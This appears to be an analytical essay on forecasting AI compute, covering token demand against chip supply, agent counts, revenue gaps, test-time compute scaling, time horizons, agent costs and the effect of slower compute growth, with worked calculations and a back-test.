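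Token counts also grow faster than the computing needed to process them. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, while people used 1.4 trillion. Most of the agents' tokens are text they have already processed, which takes much less computing than new input.

Capacity has meanwhile grown faster than Epoch AI assumed in May, at least for agents. Li found that it grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Whether a shortage arrives depends largely on the growth rates chosen, as a rough calculation shows. In Epoch AI's capacity model, the newest Nvidia racks together produce about 6 billion output tokens a second on requests with 25,000 input tokens. Those racks hold about 40% of the world's AI computing power, so all chips together might produce 15 billion. If a fifth of that serves users,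 supply is 3 billion tokens a second. For the same kind of request, Epoch AI's calculation puts software engineers' demand at 150 million tokens a second if each uses as much as Meta's average employee, or 820 million if each spends up to Apple's limit at Claude Opus prices.

| Growth per year (demand / capacity) | Years to shortage from 820 million | Years to shortage from 150 million |
|---|---|---|
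| 10× / 3.4× | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 10× / 4.6× | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| 6× / 4.6× | 4.9 | 11 |
| 4× / 4.6× | never | never |

Both demand figures cover only software engineers, so the dates are probably too late. The supply figure assumes full racks and no idle hours, which also makes the dates too late. At the top of Epoch AI's range, 4.1 billion tokens a second, a shortage would already exist.

AI companies appear to have rationed compute in 2026. Scientific American reports that in late March some heavy users of Claude reached their five-hour limits in 20 minutes. Anthropic made sessions use up their allowance faster at peak hours and stopped some outside tools, including OpenClaw, from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. A few weeks earlier, it had lowered Claude Code's default reasoning setting. OpenAI began closing Sora, its video service, while the number of developers using Codex each week rose to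 four million.

But companies would ration flat-rate plans even if chips were plentiful. A subscriber who uses AI ten times as heavily costs the provider about ten times as much but pays the same $20 a month. Lennart Heim thinks companies currently prefer usage limits to higher prices because limits let everyone keep some access. Prices therefore react late to a shortage, and a forecaster who watches only price lists will miss it. Heim also points out that OpenAI had more compute than its rivals, so Anthropic's limits may reflect how much Anthropic had ordered rather than a worldwide lack of chips.

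Chip rents are more informative. The computing power that a dollar buys has risen about 49% a year, so in a balanced market the rent of an older chip should fall by about a third each year. An H100 that rented for $2 an hour in 2025 should rent for about $1.34 a year later. If it still rents for $2, chips have become scarcer.

Anthropic's deal with SpaceX gives a rough 2026 price. If the $1.25 billion a month covered only the 280,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1, the rent would be $6.10 per H100-equivalent per hour. The deal also covers part of Colossus 2, so the actual rent is lower. At $2 per hour, the payment would cover about 860,000 H100-equivalents, more than the 620,000 that SpaceXAI had in total at the end of 2025. Anthropic therefore probably paid well over $2, unless the deal included a lot of capacity that SpaceX built in 2026. However, a single deal with a buyer in a hurry doesn't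 establish the market price, and a competitor's ability to rent out a whole site suggests that the shortage was uneven.

Token prices don't settle the question either. A crunch should raise the price of large models, and Zhu's index did stop falling between January and July 2026. But the estimated change over those months is a rise of 0.05 in logarithms, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28, which is consistent with anything from a substantial fall to a sharp rise.

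Epoch AI responds to the fear that ordinary users will lose access by arguing that smaller models can take over much of the work. If next year's small model matches today's large one, existing uses move to it and the large models serve customers who will pay for them. Companies already do some of this automatically. ChatGPT's default mode picks a model for each question, and Anthropic began offering its smaller Sonnet model by default.

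The upgrading that Fradkin and his co-authors measured partly undercuts this, since buyers used lower prices to get better models instead of saving money. Both trends can hold if the better models are also more efficient. Still, a forecast that moves all of today's work to cheap models and assumes no new work for the large ones will underestimate demand for chips. The evidence for 2026 fits an uneven shortage, worst for the largest models at peak hours and at companies that ordered too few chips. It doesn't support a general gap that triples every year.

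### How many agents the chips could run

A forecaster can also count agents instead of tokens. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, define an agent as one continuously running session of a model such as those behind Claude Code or Codex. They estimate how many could run on the chips made from 2025 to 2027:

1. Project shipments of high-bandwidth memory, one of the bottlenecks in chip production, for the three years.
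2. Convert the memory into the number of GB300 chips it could supply.
3. Multiply by the number of agents that one GB300 can run at the same time. For the most capable models, the result is 30 to 170 million agents.
4. Convert to working hours. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, or 4.2 times a 40-hour week, so 30 to 170 million agents supply the hours of about 126 to 714 million full-time workers.

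Li and Bye give 140 to 700 million workers, and the small difference at the low end comes from rounding the number of agents. (If a full-time worker takes six weeks off a year, the conversion factor rises from 4.2 to about 4.8.)

The choice of model affects the estimated number of agents far more than the memory forecast does. Stewart (2026), in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, estimates that the same chips could run 30 to 60 million agents using Claude Fable 5. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the estimate is 1.9 billion. If each agent works the hours of 4.2 full-time workers, that equals the hours of 8 billion full-time workers, about the world's population.

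Power gives a rough check on the DeepSeek figure. Nvidia reported 16 watts per agent for that model on a GB300 rack, so the chips running 1.9 billion agents would draw about 31 gigawatts. Adding the rest of the servers and the buildings brings this to 53 gigawatts. The earlier projection of power needs gave 91 gigawatts for all AI chips sold from 2025 to 2027, so the agent estimate is within a factor of two of that projection and on the cautious side. However, Nvidia's test used short contexts, and longer ones would reduce the number of agents.

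The headline number is based on every chip running agents all day. For revenue, Li and Bye more cautiously assume that 20% of the computing serves paying customers. The top models would then supply as many working hours as 28 to 140 million people, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. The figure would be lower still if agents had to wait for instructions overnight and at weekends.

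Some chips that ship late in 2027 also won't be working by the end of the year. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that computing power grows 2.5-fold a year. If shipments grow at the same rate, a one-quarter delay between sale and use cuts the three-year total by about 22%, and a two-quarter delay cuts it by 39%.

### The gap between supply and revenue

Li and Bye calculate that the chips would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year if 20% of their computing power served customers at current API prices. They compare this with the revenue of leading developers, which has been growing fivefold a year and would reach roughly $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 if the trend continued. As a check, Stewart puts annualised revenue in autumn 2026 at $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. At fivefold annual growth, the combined $105 billion would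 reach about $785 billion after 15 months, and other developers would add to that.

The supply figure implies a price of about $50 an hour. The calculation probably uses Claude Fable 5, since the range for that model and the revenue range both span a factor of two. A fifth of 30 million agents is 6 million, and $2.6 trillion divided among them is $433,000 each a year. Those 6 million agents supply as many hours as 25 million full-time workers, at $104,000 a year per worker. Reaching the upper end would take the hours of 50 million workers at the same price. Customers would have to find that much work worth $50 an hour to them by the end of 2027.

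The gap of 2.6- to 5.3-fold is therefore an inconsistency between two forecasts, and at least one of these would have to change:

- Revenue grows faster. To reach $2.6 to $5.3 trillion in 15 months, growth would have to rise from 5-fold to between 11- and 19-fold a year.
- Prices fall. If an hour of agent work cost $9 to $19 instead of $50, the same chips would bring in $1 trillion.
- Developers use less for paying customers. At current prices, 4–8% of the computing would be enough to earn $1 trillion, and the rest could go to research, training and free users.
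- Chips arrive late, stand idle or never get built.

Lower prices are the most likely way to close most of the gap, because the price of a given level of performance falls quickly. At Epoch AI's average rate, a price of $50 falls to $19 in about one and a half quarters and to $9 in about two and a half quarters. But customers who always want the newest model don't benefit from the full decline. The research share could also be well above the developers' current level, since agents now do part of the research.

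The gap suggests a risk for investors as much as it suggests growth. Chip orders show that buyers expect revenue to grow faster, or expect to profit from much cheaper AI, but they don't show that customers will pay for it. If demand follows the revenue trend and prices hold, there will be more computing capacity than customers want to buy.

### Tokens used and work delivered

Even a correct forecast of tokens or agent hours doesn't measure useful work. According to a September 2026 MIT Sloan article, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match.

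One explanation is that writing code is only part of making software. Suppose coding takes 36% of the work for a release, and the rest is deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and fixing. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, the work takes 0.36 ÷ 2.8 + 0.64 = 0.77 of the original time. Teams can then release 1.3 times as often, which matches the measured 30% increase. Making the coding infinitely fast would raise releases by only 56%. The 36% is chosen to fit the measurement, but any large share of work outside coding would limit the increase in the same way.

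Some of the extra code may also have little value. A team that can produce code cheaply will write more internal tools, throwaway experiments and features that few people want. Tokens spent on failed attempts and on re-reading old context add to the total without adding any code.

Agent hours have the same problem. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* treats the number of agents as only one factor in how much AI could speed up economic growth, along with how far AI is from fully replacing a worker. Recent tests suggest that AI cannot yet do this. In a November 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Kelly Hong gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

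A forecaster can make the conversion explicit:

*work delivered = agent hours × share of hours with work to do × share of results that people use*

After the 20% assumption, the remaining agent hours equal those of 28 to 140 million full-time workers. If agents have work for half of those hours and people use 40% of the results, the delivered work is equivalent to that of 6 to 28 million workers. Both shares are invented, and the calculation counts an hour of accepted agent work as an hour of human work. People also have to check the results, and if that takes six minutes for each hour an agent works, the upper case needs about 7 million full-time reviewers.

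## Forecasting capability from computing used at answer time

Growth in inference compute can produce better answers as well as more of them. Test-time compute is the computing a model uses to answer one problem. Using more usually raises a benchmark score, but each extra point takes more compute than the last, and eventually the score stops rising. To turn a compute forecast into a capability forecast, a forecaster needs to know how quickly the score rises with compute, where it levels off, and how much compute tasks will actually get.

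### Why scores rise with the logarithm of compute

Developers can use more computing on a problem in three ways. The model can reason for longer. It can make many separate attempts, from which a test, a person or another model picks the best. Or several agents can divide the work and pass results to one another. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls the first way serial and the second parallel. Teams of agents combine the two.

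Repeated attempts are the easiest to calculate. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

*chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

Suppose a hypothetical benchmark has 100 tasks in five groups of 20. A single attempt at a task succeeds 50% of the time in the first group, 5% in the second, 0.5% in the third, 0.05% in the fourth and never in the fifth.

| Attempts per task | Tasks solved, on average |
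|---|---|
| 1 | 11 |
| 10 | 29 |
| 100 | 49 |
| 1,000 | 68 |
| 10,000 | 80 |
| 100,000 | 80 |

Each tenfold increase brings another group within reach, so the score rises by about 19 points each time until only the impossible tasks are left. The rising part of the curve follows

*score = starting score + b × log₁₀(budget ÷ starting budget)*

where *b* is the number of points gained per tenfold increase. With *b* at 19, doubling the budget adds less than 6 points, and one more point takes 13% more computing.

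Real results often follow a straight line on a logarithmic chart. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures how well AI agents handle long tasks, cites AlphaCode, an early programming model that solved close to 0% of problems with one attempt, over 15% with 1,000 and over 30% with a million. That is about 5 percentage points per tenfold increase in attempts. But Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* uses charts with a wider range to show that the straight line is only the middle of an S-shaped curve. A forecaster who sees only the middle can't tell where gains will level off.

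The table also assumes a reliable way to recognise a correct answer. Software tests and proof checkers provide one, but most work has no such check. Brown and colleagues (2024) found that the share of problems solved by at least one attempt kept growing as the number of attempts increased over four orders of magnitude. When they chose an answer by majority vote or with a scoring model, the gains stopped after several hundred attempts. Majority voting raised the score of Google's Minerva model from 33.6% to 50.3% on a set of mathematics problems, but the gains stopped before 100 attempts, according to lecture slides from Stanford CS224R (2026).

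### A larger training run or a longer answer

A program can make up for less training by using more computing when it answers. In 2021, Andy Jones found that for programs that play the board game Hex, ten times as much computing in training could replace about 15 times as much during play. In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated that developers could cut training computing by roughly a factor of 10 by using 10 to 100 times as much for inference. Charlie Snell and colleagues tested the idea on language models in 2024. In *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time* (2026), Snell explains that developers have a reason to do this because pretraining (the first, largest stage of training) alone raises scores on the hardest reasoning tasks far too slowly.

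OpenAI turned this into a product with its o1 model in September 2024. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* recounts that three months later o1's successor, o3, scored 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which the average paid human worker scored 75%. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reported that o3 scored 76% when it used 172 times less computing. Between those two results, the score therefore rose by about 5 points for each tenfold increase in computing.

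*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) uses published benchmark runs to estimate how much extra computing at answer time makes up for less training in recent language models. Models trained with about 10²⁵ calculations needed 111,300 tokens to score 70% on the GPQA Diamond science exam, and models trained with a tenth as many needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla reports an increase of 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but the two token counts differ by 14-fold. The 14-fold figure is close to Jones's result for Hex, though a match between a board game and a science exam may be a coincidence.

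Exchanging training compute for longer reasoning reduces total computation only if the model writes few enough answers. With Ostrovsky's round figures of 10²⁶ calculations for a training run and 10¹⁴ for a response, cutting the training run tenfold saves 9 × 10²⁵ calculations. If each response then takes 14 times as many, the extra calculations cancel the saving after 69 billion responses, or 23 days at three billion messages a day. The period would be somewhat longer because the smaller model would do fewer calculations per token. A company with a popular product is therefore better off training the larger model and keeping very long reasoning for hard problems that come up rarely.

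Small models also gain less from extra tokens on hard tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models that OpenAI released together, one trained with nine times as much computing as the other. The larger model scored higher at every budget, and on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained five times as much per extra token. *Beyond Test-Time Compute Strategies* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2025) reports an older test in which step-by-step reasoning multiplied a one-billion-parameter model's energy use by 120 to 150, but the model still scored below an eight-billion-parameter model that answered directly.

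### What larger budgets do for recent models

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) has the most careful measurements. In its main experiment, six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 had budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. Each model attempted every task ten times and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts, the model learned after each submission whether it was right.

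| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line jobs) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
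| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last column shows the gain per tenfold rise in budget, calculated by dividing each gain by the logarithm of the rise. By this measure, TerminalBench has the second-steepest slope in the table, and all six models were still improving at the budget limit. McFadyen and colleagues describe the benchmark as having little room for improvement beyond the usual budget, but they raised that budget only 1.4-fold. The FrontierMath slope is the least certain because it rests on 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

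These scores also come from a lenient rule, which counts a task as solved if any submitted answer was right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmitting added 25 points if the model was told whether its answer was right and 9 if it wasn't. On every benchmark, 90% of the gain from resubmitting came within the first 14 answers.

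Newer models did better mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. They solved more tasks on all six benchmarks compared, including a set of hacking exercises, but used clearly fewer tokens per solved task on only four. A token budget that was large enough for one generation can therefore be too small for the next. AISI and the security company Irregular found that models released since November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than hacking tests usually allow.

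AISI has also measured the effect on time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes with a stated success rate. To estimate it, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* times human experts on each task and then fits a curve of each model's success against task length. On AISI's hacking exercises, the best models' horizon at 80% success was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The relationship is close to a power law:

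*horizon after ÷ horizon before = (budget after ÷ budget before)^e*

Increasing the budget 20-fold lengthened the horizon 7-fold, so the exponent *e* is ln 7 ÷ ln 20, or 0.65. Another recent model's horizon rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours with the same increase in budget, which gives 0.60. With *e* at 0.65, doubling the budget lengthens the horizon by 57%.

Evaluators who hold the token budget fixed also underestimate the speed of progress. AISI had estimated that horizons on these exercises were doubling every 4.7 months at 2.5 million tokens. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens, which would shorten the doubling time to 2.9 months.

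The same article's rule is that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week's work. These round numbers call for caution because they suggest that token use rises by a factor of roughly a thousand from a minute to an hour. AISI's fitted power law has an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0, so tokens should rise at most in proportion to human time, which is a factor of 60.

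All of these results are for models older than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so they are a better guide to the shape of the curves than to the scores the best models now reach.

### How much recent progress came from longer reasoning

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that much of the recent progress in AI comes from using more inference compute, which companies have to pay for every time someone uses a model. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* compares Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5. Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train Sonnet 3.7, and Ord assumes it started from that version of Sonnet 3.5. He drew a line through Sonnet 3.7's scores at different token counts and measured the gap between that line and Sonnet 3.5's score at Sonnet 3.5's token count. He attributes this gap to training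 alone and the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal tokens (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the 28 points took about 30 times as many tokens, or 19 points per tenfold increase.

The shares are sound as accounting, but they don't show what caused the gain. Ord says reinforcement learning taught the model to use longer reasoning productively. Giving the older model 30 times as many tokens would probably not have raised its score by 28 points, so most of the gain needed both the training and the tokens. The comparison also covers only one pair of models from one company and three benchmarks with short, checkable answers.

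Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, went further and argued that reinforcement learning by itself scales poorly. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1. On AIME problems, 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute therefore added about half as many points, so matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

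Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning improves performance largely through longer outputs, but disputes the 10,000-fold figure and the idea that the burden lasts. OpenAI removed the numbers from the charts' axes, and the slopes are based on only a few data points. Better training methods can also change the slope. In one study of small models, a newer method had more than twice the slope of an older one.

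Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year. On FrontierMath, for example, scoring about 27% took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December, and the cost fell about 3-fold over those eight months. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found the same yearly range, but also that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has required more expensive models. The burden Ord describes is therefore real at the frontier but fades within a few years for any particular ability. Epoch AI adds that the fall in cost could slow, since models below a certain size probably can't work as capable agents, however well they are trained.

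### What agents cost as their tasks get longer

If the cost of a task rises faster than its length, agents could become able to do long jobs that nobody would pay them to do. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* looks for this in a chart of each model's time horizon against the money spent per task, which METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5. Ord divided cost by horizon to get an hourly rate, which can be compared with the $120 an hour that METR's human engineers cost at best.

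| Model | Cheapest hourly rate | Rate near its longest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| o3 | $40 | $350 |
| GPT-5 | not stated | $120 at 2 hours ($13 at 45 minutes) |

Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly rates. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and that METR's trend partly reflects spending that can't keep growing. He cautioned that the chart had few models, and that METR had estimated the prices of the OpenAI models, which had the highest rates, from those of the older o1.

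Dividing the spending limit by the time horizon probably overstates the hourly rates, because METR's chart shows a limit per task and most runs finish well below it. Suppose a model completes typical two-hour tasks for $1 each, but only reaches a two-hour horizon when the limit is $10, because the longest tasks that count towards the horizon cost that much. Dividing $10 by two hours gives $5 an hour, although the typical task cost 50 cents an hour. The size of the error depends on how unevenly a model's costs are spread across tasks, so it could also distort comparisons between models.

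In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt argues that an agent's cost per task can rise because the tasks are longer, just as a person costs eight times as much for an eight-hour job as for a one-hour job. He argues that spending becomes unsustainable only if the agent's cost grows as a share of what a person would cost. He suspects that most of the gains in 2025 came from longer tasks at a steady share of human cost, though his charts use invented data.

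AISI's horizons allow a rough test. A run of 26 million tokens, one million of them output, costs $60 at the Claude Opus prices used in the earlier estimate of token demand. METR values skilled work at $150 an hour.

| Tokens per task | Cost at Opus prices | Horizon at 80% success | Cost of a person | Agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | $6 | 2 hours | $300 | 2% |
| 50 million | $115 | 14 hours | $2,100 | 5.5% |

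The agent's cost rose 20-fold because the task was 7 times as long and the agent's cost as a share of human cost was 2.9 times as high. Measured in logarithms, about two-thirds of the rise comes from the longer task, the effect Greenblatt describes, and the other third comes from the higher share of human cost, which worries Ord. Even then, the agent costs about a twentieth of what a person does, so neither effect would stop a company from using it. The calculation assumes the agent uses its full token limit and ignores the time people need to check the work.

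Agents look much less competitive on open-ended work. METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget above which people become better value than agents, and tested it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. A 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in human labour. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300, according to The Decoder. The best agent was therefore worth its cost only for roughly the first 1.3% of improvement. METR started the agents from a highly optimised record, where good ideas are scarce and more tokens help little.

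### A third more computing per task, and a few enormous runs

The average user will see only a small part of the gains from larger budgets, because growth in capacity is split between running more tasks and using more computing per task. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity has been growing about 4-fold a year. If the number of tasks grows 3-fold a year, computing per task grows by only about a third (4 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.33).

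A third more computing adds only 1.5 points on FrontierMath, at 11.7 points per tenfold increase, and lengthens the time horizon by 21%, using AISI's exponent of 0.65. Horizons have grown at least 3-fold a year, so the average user's share of new chips explains only a small part of that growth. Most of it comes from better models, more efficient software and evaluators allowing larger budgets.

The average computing per task doesn't show how unevenly a company can divide its computing, though. If a service handles a billion tasks a day and sets aside 1% of its computing for a thousand of them, each of the thousand gets 10,000 times the average, and every other task gets 1% less.

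According to a September 2026 article in Live Science, about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours to solve a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. That is 880,000 agent-hours, as many hours as a person would work full time in 440 years. In the earlier forecasts, the chips made from 2025 to 2027 total 91 gigawatts and can run 30 to 60 million of the most capable agents, which is 1.5 to 3 kilowatts per agent. At that rate, the run drew 15 to 30 megawatts, about 1% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, and used 1.3 to 2.6 gigawatt-hours, enough for four to nine billion ordinary chat answers.

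A company can therefore make a very large attempt without visibly changing its token totals. Mathematics suits such attempts because a computer can check the agents' proofs and identify a correct one. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether a hundred agents would have been enough.

### Time horizons if compute growth slows

The original METR study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that horizons at 50% success had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and predicted that limits on compute would slow this somewhat. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out by how much. Their model has two parts:

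1. A model's time horizon depends on its effective training compute, which is the training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.
2. Algorithms improve as developers spend computing on experiments, though each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

If compute and horizons have both grown at constant rates, as they did at OpenAI from 2018 to 2025, the model implies that the two growth rates are proportional:

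*future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)*

All growth rates are measured on a log scale, so if compute growth slows from 4-fold to 2-fold a year, its rate halves, and time horizons then double every 14 months instead of every seven.

The delay depends on how far away the milestone is. METR measured a horizon of 39 minutes for o1, released in December 2024, and a doubling time of 218 days. The next table applies those figures to a case where compute growth halves three years later.

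| Milestone | Years after o1, no slowdown | Years after o1, with slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 4.8 | 6.6 | 1.8 years |
| One year of work | 6.9 | 10.8 | 3.9 years |

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending plans, as journalists reported them in September 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. They project that models will complete one-month tasks with 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success the delay is seven years, because that milestone comes later and more of the time before it falls in the slow period.

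The model's designers acknowledge that the evidence for it is limited. They compared models of different sizes within two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that horizons rise with training compute along roughly the same line in both. One slope explains 91% of the variation, or 95% after a correction for models trained on too little data for their size. But the line bends at the top, and if that bend is real, returns are diminishing and the delay to one-week tasks grows from two years to seven.

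The researchers also assume that computing, not people, limits algorithmic research. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. The assumption matters much more if AI does the research. OpenAI's researchers already run several agents each, and if those agents can find better algorithms without many more experiments, progress could continue while compute growth slows, a possibility the model excludes by assumption.

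The most serious gap for forecasting inference is that the compute series covers training and experiments but not inference. METR lets models use tokens until their success rate levels off, so some of the growth in time horizons may come from longer reasoning, but in the forecasting model all of it is attributed to training and research.

Baseline growth in time horizons has also sped up. *METR Time Horizons* puts it at about 10-fold a year recently, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about 3-fold a year before 2024. Compute at OpenAI grew about 4-fold in both 2024 and 2025, so a constant ratio between compute growth and horizon growth can't explain the speed-up. The likelier cause is that developers had only just begun to scale up reinforcement learning. The same article forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of their compute.

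The slowdown has not started. OpenAI planned to triple its spending on compute in 2026, and Epoch AI expected another year of roughly 4-fold growth in capacity. But once OpenAI and Anthropic use most of the world's AI chips, sustaining 4-fold growth would require worldwide investment to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. If growth fell from 4-fold to 2.5-fold a year, any doubling time would lengthen by half under Whitfill and colleagues' formula, so 3.6 months would become 5.4.

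### Whether inference growth leads or follows

The order of events in the last two years suggests that token use follows capability. According to Epoch AI, progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, almost doubled in speed around April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizons sped up around October 2024. The large rise in token use came later, with Google's count growing over 20-fold in the year to October 2025. Agents followed the same pattern. Models released in November 2025 could suddenly use much larger budgets, and long agent sessions have grown rapidly since then. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026.

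Two episodes are too few to establish a rule, and the dates are approximate. Epoch AI notes that the speed-up roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, but it began five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1.

Inference also helps improve later models. Revenue from customers pays for chips that train the next model, and some inference serves research directly, through reinforcement learning and agents that run experiments. Chips arrive a year or more after a company decides to build a data centre, so this effect should take longer to appear than the growth in customers that a better model brings.

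Growth in inference has several causes, and each leaves different traces:

| Cause | Number of tasks | Tokens per task | Score at a fixed token budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | rises | unchanged | unchanged |
| Reinforcement learning | rises if new uses appear | rises a lot | rises a little |
| More efficient models and software | rises as prices fall | unchanged or falls | rises |

The second row follows Ord's comparison of the two Claude models. A forecaster who has only total tokens can't tell the rows apart, so a rise in tokens is weak evidence that models have improved. The last column is the most useful, but filling it in requires evaluators to publish whole curves. Noam Brown, one of the researchers behind o1, argues for publishing them in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) go further and count extra inference and better surrounding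 software as "non-model gains", which can raise capability after training ends.

Expensive runs are a better early signal than total inference, because what one company can do today at great cost usually becomes affordable:

*years to wait = log(cost now ÷ acceptable cost) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)*

Epoch AI gives the example of a programming job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it. A customer willing to pay $500 would wait two years if costs fall 10-fold a year, or 2.9 years if they fall 5-fold a year. This calculation works only for abilities that cheaper models can eventually match.

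### Running a back-test

A back-test applies a forecasting method to past data and compares the result with what happened. For capability and compute, the steps are:

1. Choose a cut-off date and use only what people knew then.
2. Choose one measure of capability, with a fixed token budget if possible.
3. Fit the relationship between compute and capability before the cut-off.
4. Forecast the next year and compare it with a simple trend that ignores compute.
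5. Repeat with inference growth one or two quarters earlier and later than the capability gains, to see which order fits better.

Published figures are enough to carry out the first four steps for OpenAI. Its computing power was about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Its best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 118.6 at the end of 2022, 125.8 in 2023, 142.3 in 2024 and 152.0 in 2025. In 2024, its compute rose 4-fold and its best score rose 16.5 points, or 27 points per tenfold increase in compute.

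| Forecast made at the end of 2024 | Gain predicted for 2025 | Score predicted | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points per tenfold rise in compute | 17.2 | 159.5 | +7.5 |
| Same gain as in 2024 | 16.5 | 158.8 | +6.7 |
| Average gain of 2023 and 2024 | 11.8 | 154.1 | +2.1 |
| Actual | 9.8 | 152.0 | |

The compute-based forecast did worst, even though it used OpenAI's actual compute growth for 2025. It failed because 2024 included the one-off jump to reasoning models, and the forecast counted the whole jump as an effect of compute. The simple average was the only forecast within the index's margin of error for GPT-5.2, which runs from 149 to 157.

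This test covers only one year at one company, and it uses all of OpenAI's computing because the share that served users in 2023 isn't public. The fifth step needs longer series than anyone has published. Google's API counts cover five quarters, which give only four growth rates, and a single model release can change the apparent order. Capability measures have the same problem. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original set had only 14 tasks lasting between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025. A forecaster who back-tests against horizons from that period should rerun the test without a few of those tasks.
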